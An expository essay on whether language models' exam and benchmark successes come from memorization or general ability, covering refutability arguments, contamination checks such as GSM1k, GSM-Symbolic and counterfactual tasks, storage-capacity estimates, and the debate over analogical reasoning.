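The claim that any success must be memorization is empty if no result could count against it. Popper made the same complaint about psychoanalysis, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* retells his example. One man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dives in to save a drowning child. A psychoanalyst can attribute the murder to a repressed desire and the rescue to the successful redirection of the same desire, so neither act could count against the theory. Likewise, if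 a model passes a fresh exam, a skeptic can say that it must have seen something similar, and if it fails, that fits the skeptic's claim too.

The claim that every success comes from memorization is empty only because "memorization" no longer has a definite meaning. If it means storing the training text, the claim is testable and false. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* compares the size of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with the size of its training text. The weights take up about 140 gigabytes and the text at least 4,000, so the model cannot hold all of it. The model can still hold many particular passages, including exam questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether it memorized any one exam. But a skeptic who attributes every success to memorization must mean something looser than storage, and should say what it is. Popper allowed that an untestable idea can become scientific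 once somebody works out how to test it.

### Why the old score earns no credit

Recall explains the old result perfectly, as a skeptic may point out, but so does ability. Fitting a known result is easy, because a person can add assumptions until it fits. Worrall complains, in a passage that Votsis quotes in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, that any core idea can be made part of a system with the right consequences.

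The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Maher that shows why people trust predictions more than accounts fitted to known results. One person watches 99 coin tosses, records the results and forecasts heads for the next toss. Another person writes down the same 100 results before the coin is tossed, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both forecast heads for the last toss, but we have good reason to trust only the second person's forecast. Guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is very unlikely, so that person probably has a reliable method.

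Some philosophers deny that it matters in itself whether a hypothesis came before or after the data. John Maynard Keynes thought that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually looks better only because its author had other grounds for it. Colin Howson gave an example in which known data strongly support a hypothesis built from them. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and concludes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share among those drawn. The dispute continues, and *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) defends fitting hypotheses to known data.

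Howson's example works because nobody doubts that all the draws come from the same urn. Similarly, a high score on the old exam is good evidence that the model would do well on more questions that are like the old ones in every relevant respect. But the two sides disagree about whether the fresh questions are like the old ones for the model. So the old score cannot favor either side, whoever is right about prediction in general, and only a forecast about the fresh questions can.

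### Putting numbers on the forecasts

Suppose the old exam has 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and the model gets 90 right. A skeptic thinks it recalled the answers. If so, guessing on a fresh exam would give it about 25, and a few easy questions might raise that to 30. A defender, who thinks the model knows the subject, predicts 88 on the fresh exam, slightly less than 90 because having seen the old questions helped a little.

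The figures matter because a vaguer forecast would be much harder to refute. Chalmers notes that "planets move in ellipses" rules out more than "planets move in closed loops", since an oval orbit would refute only the more precise claim. If the skeptic predicted only that the model will do worse on fresh questions, a score of 88 would be consistent with both sides' predictions.

Suppose the model scores 85. That is consistent with the defender's forecast, because a model with an 88% chance on each question would score 85 or lower about one time in five. It is not consistent with the skeptic's forecast, because a model with a 30% chance on each question would essentially never score 85. The skeptic should give up the claim that the model passed the old exam by recall alone. Recall may still have contributed a little. With only 100 questions on each exam, a drop from 90 to 85 is compatible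 with recall having helped on no questions or on a dozen.

A score of 60 is more awkward, because each side can present it as a victory even though both forecasts were wrong. The skeptic can say that the model lost a third of its score when the questions were new, and the defender can say that it did more than twice as well as guessing. But both forecasts missed by far too much to blame on luck. A model with a 30% chance on each question would reach 60 less than once in a billion exams, and a model with an 88% chance would fall to 60 even less often.

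If the exams were equally difficult, the natural reading is that about 60 of the 90 correct answers came from an ability that carries over to new questions, and about 30 depended on having seen the old ones. The skeptic must drop the claim that models only recall, and the defender must drop the claim that seeing the questions hardly mattered. Both could adopt the mixed account, but the score of 60 can't confirm it because they used that score to build it. Testing the account requires a third exam, on which the model should again score about 60.

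### "The fresh questions resembled the old ones"

After a score of 85, the skeptic might say that the fresh questions resembled old ones. This could well be true, since examiners tend to ask about the same things every year. It is also a much more definite claim than it sounds. On the skeptic's own figures, the model gets 90% of familiar questions right and 30% of unfamiliar ones, so about 92 of the 100 fresh questions would have to be familiar (92 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.3 ≈ 85).

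Someone who has not seen the model's answers can check this by sorting the fresh questions by whether they have a close counterpart in the old material. If 92 do, the skeptic's account remains plausible, and the examiners have learned that they need better questions. If only 50 do, the same rates give a score of 45 + 15 = 60, far below the model's actual score, so the skeptic's account doesn't explain the result.

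The claim is even easier to test if the model scored 60. Suppose the sorter finds that half of the questions have a close counterpart. The skeptic should expect about 45 correct answers on the familiar questions and only 15 on the unfamiliar ones. If the model instead has a moderate ability that does not depend on familiarity, it should have answered about 30 correctly in each half. A result of 45 and 15 would support the skeptic, who would have correctly predicted which questions the model got wrong. People would still need to answer the same questions, because the unfamiliar half might be harder.

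The same words become an evasion if the skeptic decides which questions were familiar after seeing which ones the model got right. "The model can answer only familiar questions" then means that it answers the questions it answers, which is as empty as the theorem about Eulerian polyhedra. The claim is also empty if the skeptic sets no limit on what counts as resemblance, since any two questions are alike in some respect.

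Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, comes close to this second mistake while making a fair demand of the other side. He argues that claims about models reasoning their way to new science are not yet scientific, because nobody can refute them. He wants public access to the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself and every prompt that led to a discovery, which would help to settle whether the discovery was new. But he adds that the discovery might be in the training data in another formulation or language, where a search could miss it. If a copy that no search can find is always possible, then no search can show that a result is new, even when a defender has met all of Mossel's demands. To avoid this, he would have to say how thorough a search is enough, for example one that also covers translations and standard reformulations.

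Mossel also asks for more than refutability requires. A low score on a fresh exam would refute "this model can do the subject" even if the developer kept the training data secret. Access to the data matters mainly when the score is high, because someone then needs to check how fresh the questions were.

One of Mossel's examples shows how easily a condition can change without anyone noticing. In 2022 DeepMind reported that its program AlphaTensor had discovered new methods of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Mossel counts this among the cases in which apparent discoveries turned out to be rediscoveries or products of the training data, because other researchers showed that standard search techniques could find some of the same methods. Their result suggests that the problem was easier than it had seemed, but it isn't evidence that the methods were in AlphaTensor's training data, which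 is a separate objection.

### Conditions that were there all along

A critic accused of moving the goalposts can also reply that the condition was always part of the claim and nobody had needed to state it. This is often true of "not in the training data". Hardt's rule of separate training and test sets was standard long before language models could pass exams. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits released in the 1990s, came with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and different people wrote the two sets.

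Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the weakness of theories that fit known data to overfitting, in which a theory follows the accidents of the data used to build it and so does badly on new data. Schools keep exam papers secret for a similar reason. A machine learning researcher who said that no program could pass a certain exam probably meant an exam that the program had not trained on. If the researcher later objects that the program had seen the questions, they are only stating a condition that was already part of the claim.

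This defense covers less than critics sometimes want it to. A handwritten 7 in the MNIST test set looks much like thousands of 7s in the training set, and researchers still gave programs credit for recognizing it. The old rule allowed test items of a familiar kind. Hupkes and colleagues also found that researchers do not agree on which stricter test matters most. A critic therefore can't assume that everyone understood the original claim to include "nothing similar in the training data".

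People can also rely on a condition without knowing it. In *Summits and Goalposts*, gus1365199 describes a class discussing whether a chatbot could be a friend. One student had friends known only through written messages, so the lack of a body did not seem to be an obstacle. But the student realized that these friends would expect to meet if one of them traveled nearby, and would feel hurt if the other didn't get in touch. Nobody had stated this condition because every earlier candidate for friendship could satisfy it. Similarly, critics may not discover what they meant by "reasoning" until a model does something that fits their words and still seems to lack what they had in mind.

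Legitimate refinement looks just like evasion to the other person in the conversation. Suppose someone asks a friend whether any research shows that a dietary supplement works. The friend finds a trial, and the person objects that the manufacturer paid for it. The friend finds one with public funding, and the person objects that it had twelve participants and no comparison group. To the friend, the goalposts have moved twice, but the person wanted to know all along whether to take the supplement and worded the question carelessly. The friend can check whether the person is being evasive by asking what a convincing study would look like. Someone with a real standard can usually describe it, at least roughly. If the person instead meets each study with a new objection that nobody could have foreseen, they are probably changing the standard to reject whatever the friend finds.

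Even sincere conditions can empty a claim. The claim "There is no good evidence that the supplement works" depends for its content on what studies would refute it. If the speaker requires a comparison group, researchers know how to run a trial that would count. If the speaker says "I don't trust that laboratory" and gives no reason that would apply to any other laboratory, the objection removes one study and offers no guidance about the next. And if the requirements pile up until no feasible study could meet them all, nothing can refute the claim, however reasonable each requirement was on its own. The same can happen to the claim "no model has solved a new problem by reasoning".

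### Questions to ask about an added condition

Adding "not by memorization" sharpens a claim when people can check the condition without looking at the score. They can check whether the examiners wrote a question after the training cutoff. They can also search the training data for close copies, if the developer releases it and the searchers agree beforehand on what counts as a close copy. The condition empties the claim when people can't check it separately, as with "it didn't really understand the question," unless the critic names some sign of understanding other than the answer itself.

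The condition should also apply to people and to rival systems. Gilestro gives a historical case in which it did not. In 1772, eighteen prominent Bostonians examined Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman, because printers did not believe she had written her poems. White poets faced no such examinations, and her critics treated her education as evidence that she had merely absorbed what she read. Gilestro stresses that the comparison with machines concerns only the form of the argument, and that the wrongs are not comparable. He thinks critics make the same mistake when they dismiss every success because the model has trained on something relevant, since mathematicians also learn by working through similar problems.

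Teachers discount a student's score for seeing the exam in advance, but not for studying. Applying the same rule to models means discounting questions they have seen while letting them benefit from everything else they learned. Even under this rule, models need closer checking than students, because the exam may be among the trillions of words they were trained on.

The most important question is whether the condition rules out anything new, because a condition can be easy to check and fair to everyone and still do nothing except exclude a failure. Gilestro also requires critics to fix their criteria before the evidence arrives. That is too strict if it covers the evidence that led them to revise the claim, since nobody had reason to name the fungus until people fell ill. Critics only need to fix the new condition before the next result.

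Finally, it helps to know whether the critic, or the field, was already using the condition. This affects whether the charge of goalpost moving is fair, but matters much less to whether the revised claim is good, since a new condition can be excellent. Zahar counted a change as ad hoc in one sense if it did not fit the programme's own plan for developing its theories. For a skeptic such as Kambhampati, who thinks success depends on similarity to the training data, asking what the model trained on is the obvious next step. Suppose instead that a critic has argued for years that machines cannot reason because they have no bodies, and asks about training data only after a model passes the exam. The question is still a good one, but it does not support the critic's own theory, because the lack of a body does not explain why a model should find familiar questions easier.

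## How can anyone check whether a success came from memorization?

Most methods of detecting memorization compare a model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Others involve inspecting the training data or estimating how much a model can store. Each method is designed to detect a particular kind of memorization and can give false positives.

### Questions written after the cutoff

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the engineer Horace He tested it on easy problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests and keeps old problems online. According to *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Its training data ended in September 2021. If the ten successes had been spread at random among the twenty problems, they would all have been old problems about once in 185,000 tries.

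GPT-4 could regularly solve easy contest problems from before September 5, 2021, but none from after September 12, just where its training data ends. A gradual rise in the difficulty of easy problems over the years would not produce such a sudden drop. Given only a problem's title, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest it came from, though it had no internet access, so it had certainly stored something about these contests. The experiment does not show whether it had stored whole solutions, or only parts and worked out the rest.

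OpenAI's own test of GPT-4 used recent problems and gave it a Codeforces rating of 392, in the bottom 5% of competitors. In December 2024, OpenAI reported a rating of 2727 in simulated contests for o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The Codeforces user raoxj (2024) pointed out in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* that OpenAI had published little about how it calculated such ratings. The 2727 rating is evidence against memorization only if the contests took place after o3's training data ended.

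Mathematics contests give clearer evidence. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on new contests within hours or days of each one. On the 2025 problems of HMMT, a hard contest for high-school students, models from before September 2024 scored below 10%. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of steps before answering, did much better. Some of them came out before the contest, so they cannot have trained on its problems, and their results refute the claim that models fail on any hard problem written after their training. Later in 2025, GPT-5 averaged 91% on four of that year's contests and did better than the top 1% of entrants on the two with human results. However, GPT-5 came out after those contests, so it may have trained on their problems.

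Even new contests contain some familiar questions. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school contest, and of one HMMT problem. Most of these problems were easy, and they did not affect the overall results. Researchers can apply a cutoff more strictly by training a model only on texts older than some discovery and then asking it to make that discovery.

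### A twin of an old benchmark

A new test may also be harder than the old one. To keep the difficulty the same, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write new problems that closely match those in GSM8K, a set of school math word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In a typical GSM8K problem, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624).

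GSM1k is a set of 1,205 new problems written to take about as many steps as those in GSM8K. The GSM1k team removed any problem that a second person answered differently, then removed more until the answers in both sets were of similar size. Other people, shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Two older language models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

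The newer models' scores fell by up to about 8% on the new test matched to GSM8K, more than chance would produce with so many questions. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's exact wording also tended to lose more, though this explained only about a third of the variation between models. Anyone can measure this probability without giving the model the new test.

Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6% on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. The strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lost little or nothing. If models passed only by recall, their scores should have collapsed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that either the strongest models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them, or their developers had been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data. They lean toward the first explanation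 because the French company Mistral's smaller models all showed a gap and only its largest did not, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for only one of its models.

Annual contests supply new problems similar to the old ones, so researchers don't have to write them. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human entrants' scores to adjust for any difference in difficulty. Many models did 10% to 20% better on the 2024 contest than expected from the human scores, and QwQ-Preview-32B, an open Chinese model, did about 40% better. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to appear in training data. Contamination had clearly inflated some well-known scores, by amounts that varied between models.

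A twin benchmark works only while its problems are secret. Zhang's team did not publish GSM1k at first, but it had to send the problems to the companies' servers to test commercial models. The team therefore held back a few extra problems in case the ones it sent leaked.

### Small changes to old questions

Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times, making 50 new sets of questions. For 21 of the 25 models they tested, the score on the original questions was toward the high end of the range of scores on the new sets. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. They suggested that models do not reason logically but "attempt to replicate the reasoning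 steps observed in their training data".

Agreement among 21 models is weaker evidence than it looks, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions were slightly easier than their variants, all the models would do worse on the variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh's team had tried to keep them similar. They retested 20 of the models and treated the 50 versions of a question as related, since a model that does poorly on one version will probably do poorly on the others. Only 8 of the 20 did significantly worse on the variants, and the larger numbers explained the drop for half of those 8.

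The other models' scores may still have dropped. With only 100 original questions, the score of a model that gets 85 right has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so a real drop of three or four points could easily go undetected. The original study also found a negligible drop for GPT-4o, the strongest general-purpose model it tested. Together, the two studies give little support to the general claim that models in 2024 solved these problems by memorization, though some of the smaller models may have relied on familiar wording.

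Mirzadeh and colleagues also added statements that sound relevant but do not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy on such questions fell by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

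The post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test in March 2026. Apple had not released the questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting statements and GPT-5.5 judged whether each was truly irrelevant. GPT-5.5 accepted only 117 of 945. It rejected, for example, a remark that three of a basketball player's baskets were later found to be worth two points instead of three, since this could well change the total. When all the statements were included, the models' accuracy fell much as it had in 2024. When only the 117 were included, no model lost more than about two percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

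The post concludes that the Apple findings were valid in 2024 but no longer describe the best models. But the 2024 version of GPT-4o also recovered once the ambiguous questions were removed, so better questions explain more of the change than better models do. The filter is also open to doubt, because a statement that misleads language models in general might seem ambiguous to GPT-5.5, and the filter would then remove exactly the questions that models get wrong. A second check by Claude kept 36% of the statements instead of 12%, and the drop still disappeared, but Claude is also a language model. People who had not seen the models' answers would be better judges of which statements are ambiguous.

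When Huang and colleagues rewrote problems so that the old method no longer worked, as in the round table example, every model they tested did worse. Putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt could make models more likely to reuse the old method, as one would expect if they copy the method from a similar problem without checking whether it still applies.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

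Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested whether a model's skill at a task carries over when the rules change. They built 11 counterfactual tasks, including addition in bases other than ten, a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, and chess openings with knights and bishops swapped.

A model might fail a task with a changed rule because it missed the instruction. So the study paired each task with a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer also changes under the new rule. For base nine, the model had to name the number that follows another. The number after 48 is 50, so a model that answers 49 has missed the change. GPT-4 usually passed the checks but still did considerably worse on the tasks than it did under the usual rules. Most models did better than chance on most of the tasks, which suggests that they had some general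 skill. In arithmetic, though, some went from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

Models' performance seems to depend more on how common a rule is than on how close it is to the usual one. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to ten, but the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use. Base 16 needs six extra digits, so its advantage over base 11 probably comes from more exposure during training. Adding up to 16 worked examples to the prompt improved GPT-4's results but did not close the gap with base ten.

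Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not make every altered task exactly as hard as the original. Addition in base 11 involves an extra digit, and a musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it. The comprehension check does not solve this problem, because a model can understand a rule and still find it harder to apply. The gap in scores could also be too small, since some of the altered tasks, such as drawing a house upside down, probably appear somewhere online. A similar test that used analogy puzzles in a reordered alphabet also led to a dispute.

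GPT-4 is now several generations old, but *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested newer models in a similar way, on 80 programming problems in Python and in five obscure languages. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, which work on a row of memory cells. Another, Whitespace, consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. GitHub has about 685,000 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 125 as Whitespace. The best models solved every problem in Python, but none solved more than about 11% in any of the obscure languages, even with the language's documentation in the prompt.

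Sharma and Chopra attribute much of the gap to a lack of training data, but they also note that the languages are difficult by design. Sorting a list takes far more steps in Brainfuck than in Python, even for someone who knows both. A later study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gives another reason for caution. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra let models edit files and run programs while working on problems in four of the languages. According to the blogger Vaughan (2026), GPT-5.4 then solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. GPT-5.4 solved all 80 of the Whitespace problems, after previously solving none.

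The strongest agents usually wrote Python programs that produced the obscure code, then ran and corrected them. Vaughan reports that scores fell by as much as 63 points when the researchers prohibited this. A skeptic can point out that the agents relied on a familiar language, and a defender can reply that a good programmer would do the same. Either way, the zero in Whitespace showed that GPT-5.4 could not write the code directly with at most five rounds of correction, not that it could not solve problems in an unfamiliar language.

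### Common and rare versions of the same task

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested whether models do better on common versions of a task than on rare versions that are no harder, as one would expect of programs trained to predict the next word. In a shift cipher, for example, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl", and a shift of 12 turns it into "efmk". Both take the same steps to decode, but the shift of 13 is much more common online. The models of the time did much better on the common versions of such tasks. They also did better when the correct answer was likely English text.

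McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On the original sets, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions. It got almost everything right, which left little room for a gap to appear, so the researchers made the items harder. When o1 had to sort words that all began with the letter *i*, it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. The gap also returned for shift ciphers when the hidden message was an unlikely sentence.

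Across all the cipher messages, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely ones to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote more tokens before answering when a cipher was rare. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or second letter of each word, but it needed far more tokens when using the second.

This is good evidence that familiarity helps, but it can help without memorization. A person decoding a smudged message also does better when it is an ordinary sentence, because they can guess the unclear letters. The common cipher also has its own advantage, because shifting 13 places forward gives the same letter as shifting 13 places back. A model that gets the direction wrong still decodes the message correctly, which it would not do with a shift of 12.

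Prompting also accounts for part of the gap. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that automatically generated instructions helped most with the rarer shifts, possibly because they reminded models that the alphabet starts again after Z. The evidence suggests that by 2024 models had a method that worked on rare ciphers, but less reliably on unfamiliar material. Both sides are partly right, because models relying on recall alone would not have done so well on the rare ciphers, and a fully general method would have worked equally well on rare and common ones.

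### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to look for the question in the training data. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, it took three random runs of 50 characters from each exam question, ignoring spaces and punctuation, and searched for them in the training data. Any match marked the question as contaminated. But *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* points out that this would miss a training question that had different names and numbers. For example, the problem about James's letters has 80 characters. If James becomes Maria, "he" becomes "she" and the two numbers change, no unbroken run of more than 42 characters remains, so the search would find no match even though the model had trained on the same problem with different numbers.

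A search based on similar meaning would catch such copies, once someone has decided how similar a text must be to count as a copy. But any search can show only that a copy was available to the model, not that the model learned anything from it.

Ruis and colleagues estimate which documents influenced an answer, and these estimates can pick up documents that show a method as well as copies. Because they are estimates, experiments that change the training data directly are also useful. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training models on sequences generated by explicit algorithms improved particular reasoning skills, and that the skills improved depended on the type of sequence. This supports the idea that models can learn procedures from training examples, but it doesn't show how widely they can apply them.

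Outsiders cannot run these checks on most leading commercial models because the companies do not publish their training data. They cannot search the data for a question or a rewritten copy of it, or retrain the model without the question, and they have to trust the company about when the data ends. For the same reason, Zhang's team could not rule out that the strongest models did well because their developers had cleaned the data, and Wu's team did not know how often its altered tasks appeared in training. Sharma and Chopra had to estimate how much of each language the models had seen from the number of GitHub projects in that language.

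A skeptic can always suppose that the training data contains a hidden copy, and a company can always deny it. Secret exams have a similar weakness. Balunovic and colleagues complain that when only the exam's owner can see the questions, nobody else can check the scores, and the owner may give only some companies access.

### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage capacity by training models on random data, which a model can only memorize. As they added more data, the amount each model retained leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight for models in the GPT family. Models trained on ordinary text memorized individual texts until they reached capacity, then stored less about each one and began to generalize.

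At 3.6 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 70B could store about 32 gigabytes, under 1% of its 4,000 or more gigabytes of training data. This estimate is rough because Morris's team tested models with at most 1.5 billion weights. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the experiment with different models and found only about 0.8 bits per weight. It warns that the most a model stored in the experiment is not an upper limit for all models of the same design.

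Even at the lower figure, a large model has ample room to store an exam. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. At 500 characters each, including the answers, they would take up about 5.3 million bits, or 1.5 million weights at Morris's rate, which is about 0.002% of the weights in Llama 3.1 70B.

The capacity argument is decisive when there are too many possible questions to store. There are only 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers, but about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to add two ten-digit numbers. At 3.6 bits per weight, storing even one bit for each ten-digit sum would take about 300 million times as many weights as Llama 3.1 70B has. A model that reliably adds random ten-digit numbers must therefore use some procedure. The argument doesn't identify that procedure, which could be the method children learn, a collection of heuristics or something else.

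### What a drop in score does and doesn't mean

A model can do worse on new questions because they are harder, as with larger numbers or an extra digit, or because their format is unfamiliar. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples in the prompt, or asked for the solution as a short program, the drop was no longer significant for five of the eight models that had shown one. Automatic marking can also lower scores by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected way. Zhang's team checked some answers by hand and found that such errors made little difference.

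The best way to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity is to use a control that shares only one of them with the test. Human solving times and older models served this purpose for GSM1k. In EsoLang-Bench, the Python results showed that the problems were solvable, but there was no comparable control for the difficulty of the languages. Testing people who had equal time to learn the rules would have been a useful comparison.

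A model can also show no drop on altered questions without having learned anything very general. Suppose a developer uses Apple's public templates to generate a million new word problems with correct answers and trains a model on them. The model will probably do as well on the next thousand variants as on the originals. It would have generalized to new names and numbers, but it might still fail on problems that need a different sequence of steps. Balunovic and colleagues make this objection to altered questions in general, because such questions require the same reasoning as the originals.

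shash42 takes the point further and argues that developers now need only a description of a type of task to train a model to do well on it. If so, a new contest every year may not be enough, because next year's problems will probably be of the same type. On this view, a fair test of general ability has to keep changing in ways that developers cannot predict. But training on a whole type of task is not the same as memorizing the exam, and a critic who calls it memorization is using the word in a much broader sense.

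These methods go wrong in different ways, so a conclusion is much safer when two of them agree. For example, larger numbers in the problems can explain a drop in accuracy on Apple's variants, but not why GPT-4 solved easy Codeforces problems published up to September 2021 and failed on later ones.

| Method | What it can show | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written after the cutoff | Whether success depends on having seen those questions | New questions may be harder, or may resemble old ones |
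| A twin of an old benchmark | How much exposure to the original questions raised the score | The two sets may not match exactly in difficulty |
| Old questions with new names or numbers | Whether success depends on the original wording or values | Larger numbers, and chance when there are few original questions |
| Old questions with misleading or altered conditions | Whether a model applies a familiar method where it doesn't fit | Ambiguous wording, or a harder problem |
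| Familiar tasks with one rule changed | Whether a skill carries over to unfamiliar rules | The altered task may be harder even for a model that understands the rule |
| Common and rare versions of a task | Whether performance depends on familiarity | Likely answers are easier to guess, and near-perfect scores hide gaps |
| Searching or tracing the training data | Whether a copy was available, or which documents shaped an answer | Reworded copies escape simple searches, and most companies keep the data secret |
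| Measuring storage capacity | Whether a model could have stored every possible answer | Almost any single exam is small enough to store |

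## What did the dispute over analogies show about both sides' revisions?

From 2022 to 2026, several groups of researchers argued over whether language models can reason by analogy, and much of the argument was about a familiar task with one rule changed. Both sides revised their claims and usually published new data when they did, so readers can check whether each revision made a new prediction that could have failed.

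### GPT-3 and the students

If the string "abcd" changes to "abce", what should "ijkl" change to? Most people answer "ijkm", because they see the first change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Few answer "ijke", which follows the rule that the last letter becomes *e*. The cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell used letter strings like these to study how people notice abstract similarities.

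Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave letter-string analogies to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In one of the harder problems, "abc" changes to "abd" and the solver must change "cold cool warm" in the same way. They also invented digit matrices, a text version of the picture puzzles in Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. The solver must fill in the empty bottom-right cell of a grid of numbers. If the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the answer is 6.

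GPT-3 beat the students' average on the letter strings and on the matrices, though one of the 40 students who did the matrices got every one right. GPT-3 tended to struggle with the same problems as the students. The students were clearly better at judging which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third. GPT-3 also failed at a children's puzzle about moving gumballs into a bowl that is out of reach, even after reading a story that hinted at the solution. But it could list which parts of the story matched which parts of the puzzle, so Webb and colleagues attributed this failure to a poor grasp of physical objects rather than an inability to draw analogies. They concluded that GPT-3 had "a very general capacity" to find and extend patterns of relations without training on the task.

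The digit matrices were the best evidence for this claim, because nobody had published such puzzles before, so GPT-3 could not have trained on them. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) found the same effect on the matrices with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. The letter strings were weaker evidence because web pages discuss them, and Webb's team acknowledged to the journal's reviewers that GPT-3 might have trained on some.

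### A shuffled alphabet

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the alphabet, printed the new order in the prompt and gave GPT-3 the simplest kinds of letter-string problem. They also doubled the step size, so that in the ordinary alphabet "abcd" might become "abcf". They reasoned that if GPT-3 could solve unfamiliar problems, it should do about as well with either alphabet.

GPT-3 got under 10% right on four of the six problem types. Printing the ordinary alphabet in the prompt had made little difference, so the longer prompt did not cause the failure. Hodel and West had turned "not by memorization" into a condition that anyone could check, and the result supported their position.

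The two exceptions were removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order. Hodel and West suggested that GPT-3 did better on these because it only had to delete or rearrange the given letters, without finding a new one in the alphabet. They proposed this explanation after seeing the scores, but researchers could later test it on other models and alphabets.

A shuffled alphabet may also be harder to use, and the first version of the response included no human participants, so it could not measure how much harder. Even with the ordinary alphabet, doubling the steps cut GPT-3's score to about 30% on one type of problem and below 20% on another.

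### The same problems for people and models

In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave altered problems to 136 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They extended the study to 263 people in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They made 28 alphabets by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and made others from symbols.

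On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, and their scores barely changed from one alphabet to another. GPT-3 averaged 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%, and all three dropped sharply when the alphabet was unfamiliar, most of all with symbols. Lewis and Mitchell's participants also did better than Webb's students on the simplest problems in the ordinary alphabet, so GPT-3's lead there depended partly on which people it was compared with. The gap between people and GPT-4 was much smaller on puzzles with three added complications, such as a reversed order or extra letters to ignore, where people averaged 26% and GPT-4 about 20%.

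A defender might say that the models had not understood the new alphabets. Lewis and Mitchell checked this by asking the models which letter came just after or just before a given one. GPT-4 was almost always right. GPT-3.5 was less reliable. When the letters involved had moved, it named the preceding letter correctly only 75% of the time.

### "It is only counting"

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the models were failing at counting. One of the problems used a shuffled alphabet that began with "x y l k w b f z t n" and ended with "p d i c s e".

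In one problem, which uses a reordered alphabet, "bfzt" changes to "bfzn" and the solver must change "pdic" in the same way. The letters *b*, *f*, *z* and *t* are 6th to 9th in this alphabet and *n* is 10th, so the last letter has moved forward one place. The *c* in "pdic" is 24th and *s* is next, so the answer is "pdis". Webb's team argued that a solver has to work out these positions before drawing any analogy, and language models were known to count badly.

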